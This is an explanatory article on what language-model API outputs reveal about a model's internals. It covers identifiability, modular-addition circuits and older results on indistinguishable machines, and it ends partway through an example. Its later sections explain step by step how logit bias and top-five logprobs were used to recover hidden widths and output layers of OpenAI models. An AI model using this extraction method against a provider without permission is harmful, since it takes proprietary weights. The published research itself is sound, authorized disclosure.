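# What API Outputs Can and Cannot Show About the Inside of a Language Model

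## What an API returns and what counts as evidence about the inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, called a token. The companies behind the strongest models keep the weights, the billions of learned numbers that define the network, on their own servers. They sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send a prompt and receive an answer. API output is whatever this interface returns to the customer. It always includes text and sometimes includes probabilities and token counts, and the customer can add the response time by measuring it.

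Outsiders who study language models mostly do black-box work, using only inputs and outputs. White-box work requires the weights and the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. These are available to everyone only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Black-box researchers have still drawn conclusions about the inside of a model, from its size to its motives. Some of these conclusions were right, such as measurements of how wide certain commercial models are. Others failed, often because a different mechanism would have produced the same outputs.

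### From prompt to token

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "The capital of France is", software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding, and in this model a row holds 4,096 numbers. The row is the token's first hidden state, and its length is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

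The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part computes, for each token, a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it, so the state at "is" can include information about France. The feed-forward part transforms each token's state separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state, so by the end of the last layer the 4,096 numbers in each state have changed 64 times. Researchers also call these numbers activations.

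Only the state of the last token matters for the next word. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, set out the final steps. A normalisation step divides the state by its root mean square, which gives every state the same length, and usually applies a learned rescaling. The result is the last hidden state, h. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, and it turns h into one raw score, or logit, for each token:

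z = Wh

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting, and higher values flatten the distribution. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with logits 5, 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding; at T = 2 the probability of "Paris" drops to 0.74. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

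Many APIs report the logarithm of a probability, called the logprob. At T = 1, the three logprobs are −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07. Adding 10 to every logit would leave them unchanged, because softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. The logprobs here still preserve the differences between logits, so "Paris" is 3 higher than "Lyon" in both.

In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many sub-networks, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Expert routing is the choice of which sub-networks process each token. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts, such as attention components and feed-forward units, that carries out a particular computation. None of this appears in an API's output. For a single token, the hidden states after each layer of Llama 3.1 8B come to 131,072 numbers, while an API with a high limit returns 20 logprobs.

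### What a user can observe

Six channels carry information to the user, though few APIs offer all of them.

- Text. A user who repeats a request gets a sample from the model's distribution, and can estimate a token's probability by counting even where the API reports none.
- Logprobs, for the chosen token and often for a few runners-up. They are much finer than text but still noisy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got values that wandered around an average. Servers process many customers' requests together and on different machines, which disturbs the arithmetic slightly.
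- Logit bias, a setting that lets the user add a number to chosen tokens' logits before sampling. It is really an input, but it can push into view a token that would otherwise almost never appear.
- Response time. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, use the delay before the first token. With a long prompt, that delay mostly reflects the work of running the whole prompt through the layers.
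- Token counts, which providers report for billing. For models that write out reasoning before they answer, the counts include tokens the user never sees.
- Reasoning summaries, which give a shortened account of that hidden text.

In late 2026, the three largest American providers' API offerings depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists logit bias between −100 and 100 and up to 20 logprobs per position, with the caveat that support varies between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out logprobs and temperature unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no logprobs. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, so they presumably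 return no logprobs either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI still lists without a shutdown date, are older exceptions to the trend. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs to Chauvin and colleagues in 2025.

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits, a change that followed attacks published in 2024. But OpenAI's reference page still lists the setting, so a researcher has to test whether a given model accepts it. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning text, but it returns a summary on request and gives the exact number of reasoning tokens.

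Anthropic offers less access. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format but ignores logprobs and logit bias, and always returns an empty logprobs field. The interface raises no error for most unsupported settings, so an experimenter who sets a logit bias will get an ordinary answer and may take it for a biased one. Recent Claude models reject any non-default temperature, so experimenters cannot flatten the distribution to make rare tokens appear more often. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that users never see these models' raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and from Claude 5 onwards users have to ask for it. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning, so the billed token count does not match the visible text.

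Google has moved partly in the other direction. Its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reported that the older request method returns logprobs on Vertex AI but a newer one lacks the fields. Google's cloud client library also has an option to include the model's "thoughts" in the response, when they are available.

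Chauvin and colleagues published the best count across the wider market in December 2025. They used OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found 813 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one provider. They sent each endpoint a one-token request. Of the 710 that answered properly, 164 (23%) returned logprobs when asked. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8 and the rest returned 20. The 23% isn't weighted by how many people use each endpoint, and the 164 include many that serve open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, whose internals anyone can study. For the most capable closed models, a researcher in late 2026 often has only text, timing, token counts and a summary.

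### When an output settles a claim

Whether API output supports a claim about the inside of a model depends on what else could have produced that output. To test a claim, a researcher first states the assumptions, for instance that the model ends in a softmax and that the API reports probabilities unaltered. The researcher then forms the candidate set, which contains every mechanism that satisfies the assumptions and fits the observed outputs, allowing for noise. Statisticians call the claim identified if it is true of every mechanism in the set. If it is false for even one, the outputs have not established the claim, though it may still be true.

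Suppose an API returns, after "The capital of France is", a logprob of −0.07 for "Paris" and −3.07 for "Lyon".

- Settled: the logit for "Paris" was 3 higher than the logit for "Lyon".
- Open: the model got "Paris" from a fact stored in its weights.

Given the two assumptions above and a temperature of 1, the settled claim follows by subtraction, regardless of what the layers below were doing. The other claim remains open because a different mechanism could produce exactly the same two numbers. Providers often put their own instructions before the user's prompt, and if these included a list of capitals, attention could have copied the answer from there.

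Even the settled claim depends on an assumption about temperature. Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs at a temperature of 1 regardless of the user's setting, while Ellis and colleagues model an API that reports them after temperature scaling. At a temperature setting of 2, a logprob gap of 3 means a logit gap of 3 under the first convention and 6 under the second, so a researcher who doesn't state the convention can get the logit gap wrong by a factor of two.

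More outputs help rule out candidate explanations only when those explanations predict different outputs. Correct answers about two hundred countries would make a short list in the instructions a poor explanation, but they would not show whether the stored fact takes effect in the tenth layer or the twentieth if both arrangements give the same answers to every prompt. Experiments on inputs and outputs cannot identify some mechanisms, a result with a long history in the theory of machines.

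By this standard, Google overstated what logprobs show when it announced them with the words "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Logprobs show how the model ranked the tokens it could have written next, but not how it arrived at that ranking. Summaries require more assumptions. To infer the computation behind an answer from one of Anthropic's summaries, a researcher must assume that the summarising model left out nothing important and that the written reasoning reflects what the network did. The researcher would need the second assumption even if they had the raw text.

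Many useful claims fail the test and deserve a hearing anyway, because engineers tend to build models in similar ways. If two mechanisms A and B predict the observed output equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | output) / P(B | output) = P(A) / P(B)

The output has not changed the odds between them. Any preference for A has to come from prior evidence, such as how often developers choose A. Such evidence can be a good reason to prefer A, provided the researcher states it so that others can judge whether it applies to the model in question.

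Ellis and colleagues provide a worked example in their estimates of depth, the number of layers. They model the response time t for a long prompt as

t ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the width. The constants α and β absorb the speed of the hardware and software. Depth is not identified here, since a model with twice the layers on a system twice as fast has the same β · L and takes the same time. To get an estimate, the researchers fit α and β on open models and assume that the target shares them. For the total number of parameters they add proportions typical of Llama-style models, by default a feed-forward part 3.5 times as wide as the hidden state. They also round their estimates of width to a multiple of 128, because developers nearly always pick such numbers.

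The researchers tested estimates based on these construction habits on 32 open models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers supplied an accurate width. The Qwen 3.5 family needed a different β from the others. Given these results, "this model probably has about 40 layers" is a legitimate but loose claim. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers had not tried the timing method across varied serving systems. Anyone who applies it to a much larger commercial model on unknown hardware needs further reason to think the same constants hold.

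## Networks that give the same answers through different circuits

People use addition modulo 12 when they read a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Addition modulo 59 works the same way on a clock face with 59 numbers, 0 to 58. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. Two networks that get them all right give the same answer to every possible question, but they may compute those answers differently.

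Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this in small transformers, the attention-based design that language models use. They trained each network on 80% of the questions and discarded any that made a mistake on the other 20%. Among the remaining networks, they found at least two algorithms, which they named Clock and Pizza.

### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms start by placing the 59 numbers around a circle. The number a gets the position

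E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets the spacing. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, as on a clock face. With k = 17, each number sits 17/59 of a full turn from the one before. A trained network usually has several circles with different values of k and adds up the logits from all of them.

Clock adds the two angles. It relies on a trigonometric identity,

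cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

and a matching one for the sine. The output layer then compares the resulting position with that of each possible answer c, which gives the logit

Clock: Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. To use the identity, the network has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, which attention makes possible. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this algorithm in a similar network.

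Pizza uses the midpoint between the two positions, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The network still has to double the half-angle in this expression. It does so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Feed-forward units can compute absolute values easily, so Pizza never has to multiply the inputs together. Its logit is

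Pizza: Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is close to zero when the inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which makes the answer hard to read. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

The sums 9 + 2 and 48 + 22 both equal 11 modulo 59, since 70 − 59 = 11. On the circle with k = 17, Clock gives the answer 11 a logit of 1 in both cases. Pizza gives it |cos(17π × 7/59)| = 0.999 for 9 + 2, but only |cos(17π × 26/59)| = 0.027 for 48 + 22. The answer 11 still has the highest logit, because the extra factor shrinks all 59 logits by the same proportion, but for 48 + 22 a small error elsewhere in the network could give another number the highest logit.

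Using several circles reduces this risk, since inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three circles it was 91.4%. The main circles in that network had k = 17, 3 and 44. The formulas for these circles leave out the overall scale of the logits, which depends on training. Adding the three formulas gives the following leads for the right answer, 11, over the wrong answer, 12.

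| Question | a − b | Lead of 11 over 12, Clock | Lead of 11 over 12, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 2 | 7 | 2.31 | 2.05 |
| 48 + 22 | 26 | 2.31 | 0.41 |

A user who sees only the top answer gets "11" every time. A user with logprobs for both tokens can subtract one from the other to find how far "11" leads. That lead stays the same under Clock and drops to a fifth under Pizza.

A user could get the same information from text by sampling many answers and counting the mistakes, but this would take millions of requests for one Pizza network in the study. Its average loss was about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which means that wrong answers typically had a combined probability below one in a million.

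### How far the logits settle the matter

Trained networks follow the formulas only roughly, so Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varied among questions with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation across all questions. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit and near 1 if it has little influence. A network with constant attention, which gives every token equal weight, scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. Pizza networks typically fall between 0 and 0.4 and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1.

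Computing this ratio requires the logits but not the weights. Logprobs determine the logits only up to a constant for each question. With all 59 logprobs, a researcher could recover the logits here by subtracting the average logprob from each one, because in both formulas the logits for a question add up to zero. This wouldn't be possible with an API that returns only 20 logprobs, although the comparison in the table would still work if both tokens were among the 20.

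White-box tests gave results consistent with the logits. The researchers measured how the logits responded to small changes in each input's embedding. Pizza uses the average of the two embeddings, so both inputs should have the same effect. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network, compared with 33% in the ordinary one. When the researchers restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

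The researchers could tell the two algorithms apart from the logits only because they already had formulas for both. The same logits are weaker evidence when other algorithms are possible. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later study. A network may also run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

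Another design had no attention and concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high, as in Clock networks, though its logits showed a somewhat different pattern. Logits that don't depend on a − b are therefore good evidence against a Pizza network, but they don't establish that the network is a Clock.

A logit that does depend on a − b is also compatible with more than one circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the sines and cosines of two angles x and y contains the factor cos((x − y)/2), so many circuits that begin by adding the two embeddings will produce the same pattern. For this reason, they define Pizza by its output pattern rather than by one particular circuit.

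Knowing a network's architecture gives some indication of which circuit it uses. As the researchers went from constant to ordinary attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. But by raising the width to 1,024, the researchers also got a Pizza network with ordinary attention after several tries.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms may also be less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines neurons in both kinds of network and gives one description for both. Each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the clusters together single out one number. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. A researcher can apply this description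 without knowing which of the two algorithms a network uses, but the evidence for it came from inside the networks.

### Matching outputs, different representations

More detailed outputs helped with modular addition because the two algorithms produced different logits, but more detail doesn't always help. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained others to draw the same pictures by gradient descent, the usual method.

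Every hidden unit also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw each unit as a picture. The evolved networks were fairly orderly inside. The trained ones had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation, though this wasn't visible in the finished pictures. Information that belongs together was split into separate pieces, and these pieces interfered with functions that should have been independent.

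*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. Suppose two networks draw the same face. Changing one weight might move only the mouth in one network but smear the whole face in the other. An API user cannot run this kind of test.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same disorder and that it harms generalisation and later learning. If they are right, some of the difference should eventually show up in the outputs. But they compared small networks that draw one picture each, and their claim about large models is still a hypothesis.

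Access to the weights lets researchers intervene on a network, but it doesn't guarantee a single explanation of how the network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Neither of the two common strategies gave a unique result. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

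One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true, the unit computes AND. If "high" means false, it computes OR, because its output is false only when both inputs are false.

Despite these results, weights still show more about a network than outputs do. The weights determine every number the network computes, and white-box tests of the constant-attention network ruled out Clock. It remains unclear which human description of those numbers to prefer. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which would at least reduce the number of candidates.

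### Two older results on indistinguishable machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied the same problem in sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and each state has a fixed output. An experimenter chooses the inputs and records the outputs without looking inside.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. For any such experiment, some other machine would have produced the same record but would behave differently later. For example, a machine that always outputs 0 and one that switches to 1 at step 1,001 give identical outputs for the first thousand steps.

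The theorem applies only to a machine that is "completely unknown". If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will show how it will behave from then on. The experiment still can't show how the machine is built, because a machine with duplicate states can behave exactly like a smaller one without them.

The modular addition networks accept only 3,481 questions, so a researcher can observe every answer, and the only uncertainty left is how the networks compute them. A language model also has a finite number of possible prompts, but far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

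Psychologists reached a related result in a dispute about mental images. One camp held that people store images in picture-like form, and the other that they store abstract statements about what an image contains. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between them, because a theory of representation makes no predictions until it also specifies the processes that use the representation. Two theories with different representations can then predict the same behaviour if their processes differ in a way that compensates.

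Anderson gave a proof. Suppose a theory encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation E(S), changes it by a process T and turns the result into a response by a process D. A rival theory uses a different encoding, E*. Suppose also that a one-to-one function f translates the original representations into the rival ones, that both f and its inverse are computable, and that E*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus. Then define the rival's processes as

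T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The rival translates its representation back, applies the original process and translates the result forward again. The translations cancel, so

D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

and both theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

Anderson applied the argument to an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In a pictorial theory, the mind can store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind can store a list of lines, lengths and angles and change the orientation angle in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to decide when the letter is tilted further.

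The proof holds only if the rival representation preserves every distinction that the original makes. It gives equal response times only under the further assumption that each step of the rival takes exactly as long as the corresponding original step, even if the rival's step includes two translations. An experiment can still refute a representation together with its processes, and it then refutes every equivalent combination. Anderson accepted that physiological data could in principle decide between equivalent combinations, but doubted that such data were within reach.

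### Replies to Anderson and their force for networks

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, denied that an invertible function always connects the states of rival theories, and argued that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, objected that a theory must also specify the mind's fixed architecture, meaning its basic operations, and that researchers need independent evidence for that architecture. Given that evidence, a rival theory that translates back and forth at every step has to account for the extra work. Response times, resource limits and simplicity can then count against it even if its answers match.

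Anderson had already acknowledged that efficiency and simplicity might show whether the mind uses one code or several, but not what the codes are like. But even on the number of codes, the two criteria conflicted. Simplicity favoured one propositional code for everything, while efficiency favoured three, for visual, verbal and abstract information.

Response time reveals little about which circuit a neural network uses to produce a single token. Two transformers of the same shape carry out the same sequence of matrix multiplications whether they use Clock or Pizza, and 48 + 22 takes as long as 9 + 2. Psychologists could learn from response times because people needed longer for larger rotations. In a language model, the time for a prompt of a given length varies mostly with how many tokens the model writes. Timing can therefore help estimate a model's overall size, as in the depth estimates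 of Ellis and colleagues, or how much it writes before it answers.

Resource limits carry over better. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps an algorithm can take before the network produces the next token. Constant attention similarly removes the multiplication that the Clock algorithm normally gets from attention. But an outsider can use such limits only if they know them, and some of Anderson's translations require no extra resources, so the limits cannot rule them out.

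Take a transformer without normalisation steps, like those in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, and choose any invertible matrix M of the right size. Multiply by M everything that the network adds to its hidden states, including the embeddings, and compensate with M⁻¹ wherever a layer reads them. Every hidden state h becomes Mh, but the logits are unchanged:

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

Here M corresponds to Anderson's f. The new network has the same shape and takes the same time to run, so neither response times nor resource limits are evidence against it. It arguably runs the same algorithm in different coordinates, but no one could determine the fifth number in such a network's hidden state from any set of outputs.

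Simplicity is the weakest of the three criteria, because the algorithm that looks simple to a person may not be the one that training tends to produce. Clock is more familiar than Pizza and works well on opposite inputs, yet many of the trained networks used Pizza. In the picture-drawing networks, gradient descent also produced a disordered solution when a tidier one existed.

A better guide is how often training produces each mechanism, which researchers can count in networks they can inspect. These counts can serve as prior odds for networks they can't inspect, but they may not transfer well even between small networks. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the share of networks with circular embeddings fell from 34% with one layer to 6% with four.

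## Recovering the output layer of OpenAI models

A change of coordinates alters the values in a hidden state but not the number of values, called the width, which outsiders can measure. In early 2024, two teams did so for commercial models whose designs OpenAI had kept secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the widths of five models, all of which OpenAI confirmed, and copied the output layers of two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same idea on another version of GPT-3.5, but they had to guess at the last step, and OpenAI did not confirm their result.

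### How logits reveal the width

For a model with width d and a vocabulary of v tokens, the matrix W in z = Wh has v rows and d columns. Suppose a user sends n prompts and writes the logits for each prompt as one column of a matrix Z. Then

Z = W [h₁ h₂ … hₙ] = WH

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. W has only d columns and H has only d rows, so neither can have a rank above d. A product never has a higher rank than its factors, which gives

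rank(Z) ≤ d

If W and H both have rank d, Z also has rank d. Each further prompt then adds a column to Z that is a weighted sum of the earlier ones.

As a small example, take an invented model with width 2 and five tokens. In W, "red" has the row (1, 0), "blue" (0, 1), "green" (1, 1), "black" (1, −1) and "white" (−1, 2). Four prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, −1) and (1, −2). The user sees none of this, only the logits:

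| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| green | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| black | 1 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| white | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

Four columns of five unrelated numbers would almost certainly be linearly independent. Here the third column is twice the first minus the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. The matrix has rank 2, which is the model's width.

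Rounding errors complicate this because they make every column slightly independent of the rest. Both teams therefore used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. The table's singular values are 10.95, 6.71, 0 and 0, so its rank is 2. With rounded logits, the last two would be tiny instead of zero, and the user would look for the sharp drop after the second. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Once they had sent more than 2,048 prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing.

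The logits also contain a distorted copy of W. The first two columns of the table assign "red" the pair (2, 1), "blue" (1, 3) and "green" (3, 4). These pairs are the rows of WG, where G is the matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. G is a change of coordinates, like the matrix M in the previous section, so the user cannot determine it. The user can still learn some facts about W. For example, the row for "green" is the sum of the rows for "red" and "blue" whatever G is. But G can change angles, and the rows for "red" and "blue" are at right angles in W but not in the copy.

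Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can recover W exactly from a transformer's logits. However, the normalisation step before the output layer puts the hidden states on a sphere, so a user can in principle recover W up to a rotation or reflection. This requires solving a system of equations with about d²/2 unknowns, which the team did only for Pythia-14M, a very small model. If a provider stores weights in 4 or 8 bits, perhaps only one version of WG consists entirely of permitted values, but finding it is computationally hard in general.

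### Full logits from five logprobs

No commercial API returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let users set a logit bias for up to 300 tokens.

Together, these two features were enough. Let R be the most likely token after some prompt. The user adds a bias B to four other tokens, enough to lift them into the top five, and receives the logprobs y of all five. Differences between logprobs are differences between logits, so the user only has to correct for the bias:

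z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

Suppose a user sends the prompt "The capital of France is" and adds 10 to the logit of "turnip", and the API returns log probabilities of −0.05 for "Paris" and −3.05 for "turnip". The original logit of "turnip" was therefore 3 + 10 = 13 below that of "Paris". Without the bias, "turnip" would have had a probability of about two in a million and would not have appeared in the top five.

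Each request lifts four more tokens into the top five, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt. A user who wants only the width, d, needs slightly more than d tokens, as long as they are the same ones for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues saved requests by using the bias to make the model keep repeating one token while four others stayed in the top five. Each repetition lengthened the text and so counted as a new prompt.

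This method gives the logits for each prompt only up to an additive constant. The rank argument still works, because subtracting the average logit from each column is the same as subtracting the average row of W from every row of W, which still leaves only d columns.

Logits can also be recovered without logprobs. A user can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the smallest bias that works equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The team's best method without logprobs took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request when the API returned logprobs.

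### Five widths that OpenAI confirmed

The team first tested the method on six open models, and for five of them it measured the width with an error of at most 1. With OpenAI's permission, they then applied it to five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
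| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI told the researchers that all five numbers were exactly right but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared their copy of W with the real weights, after choosing the G that gave the best match. The typical error was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ada and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for babbage. For comparison, a random matrix was off by about 2 × 10⁻² in the tests on open models. The researchers did not copy the output layers of the other three models, to keep the weights secure, and they deleted the data from the attack.

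Few claims about the inside of a closed model have been checked this way. Earlier estimates of the size of OpenAI's models came from comparing their benchmark scores with those of models of known size. Such an estimate is too high if a company trains a small model unusually well, whereas the rank of the logits does not depend on the quality of the model's answers.

The same logits revealed which kind of normalisation the models used. LayerNorm, the older of two common kinds, subtracts the average from each hidden state and usually adds a fixed learned vector afterwards. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts cancels the effect of this vector and lowers the rank by one. With RMSNorm, which does not subtract an average from the hidden state, the rank stays the same. The singular values of ada and babbage showed the drop. The researchers expected this because GPT-3 models inherited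 almost all of their architecture from GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

### A measurement and two guesses

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta collected nearly 6,000 sets of logits from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. When they repeated a request, OpenAI's servers returned slightly different numbers. The researchers treated the API as returning one of a few fixed sets of logits at random, and used the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens to tell which set a response belonged to.

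The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width at 4,096, lower than the measurement alone suggests, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and any faulty outputs in the collection would have added dimensions. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a model with a width of 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600.

Neither reason is strong. The researchers didn't show that any of their outputs were corrupted, let alone about 500 of them. Powers of two are common but far from universal. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and Meta's first LLaMA models include widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608 is inside the measured range and would fit the data without any faulty outputs. Like nearly all widths, it is a multiple of 128. Carlini and colleagues knew the true width of a version released a few months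 earlier, but they had agreed to keep it secret.

Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters (those it uses for any one token). They argued that a very different number would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and that such models often perform worse. They added that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

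The logits don't reveal how many layers a model has. A standard transformer layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights, so 32 layers of width 4,096 have about 6.4 billion weights and 64 layers have twice as many. Both models would show the same drop in singular values. The estimate of 7 billion is therefore based on other developers' models and on a width that was already a guess.

### When the rank differs from the width

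The sixth open model Carlini and colleagues tested was GPT-2 Small. Its width is 768, but the attack found 757. To find out why, they ran the model on 10,000 inputs and examined its last hidden states directly. At the model's usual numerical precision, the states varied in only 757 directions. At a higher precision, they varied in all 768, but much less in about a dozen of them.

So the method counts the directions that the hidden states use strongly enough to remain detectable after rounding. In exact arithmetic, this count is a lower limit on the width, because rank(Z) ≤ d. Finlayson and colleagues were more concerned about faulty outputs and treated their range for gpt-3.5-turbo as an upper limit. That requires the extra assumption that the model uses all its dimensions, which is false for GPT-2 Small.

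A provider can also deliberately mislead users about the width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's output layer and appended random noise to each hidden state to match. They kept the new columns small enough not to change the model's predictions noticeably. The attack then gave a width of 1,024. Because the altered output layer does have 1,024 columns, the outputs can't reveal the trick. The company's confirmation rules this out for the five OpenAI models, but anyone measuring another closed model has to assume that the provider hasn't done it.

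Storing weights at lower precision did not impair the method. The researchers compressed LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 bits and then to 4 bits, and found the same width with the same number of requests each time.

### Why the method stops at one layer

Once users have WG, they can compute the last hidden state from any set of logits, in unknown coordinates, and study what information it contains. They can't repeat the procedure on the layer below, because the rank argument only works when the outputs are a fixed matrix times something else. Below W, the model normalises its hidden states, applies non-linear functions to them and mixes information between tokens. According to the team's blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a single non-linear step is enough to break the attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output layer accounts for about 525 million of the 8 billion weights,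 so recovering it would leave the other 93% unknown.

For some much smaller networks, outsiders have recovered almost everything. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, and each bend marks an input at which a unit switches on or off. Take a network with a single unit:

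f(x) = 5 · max(0, 2x − 6)

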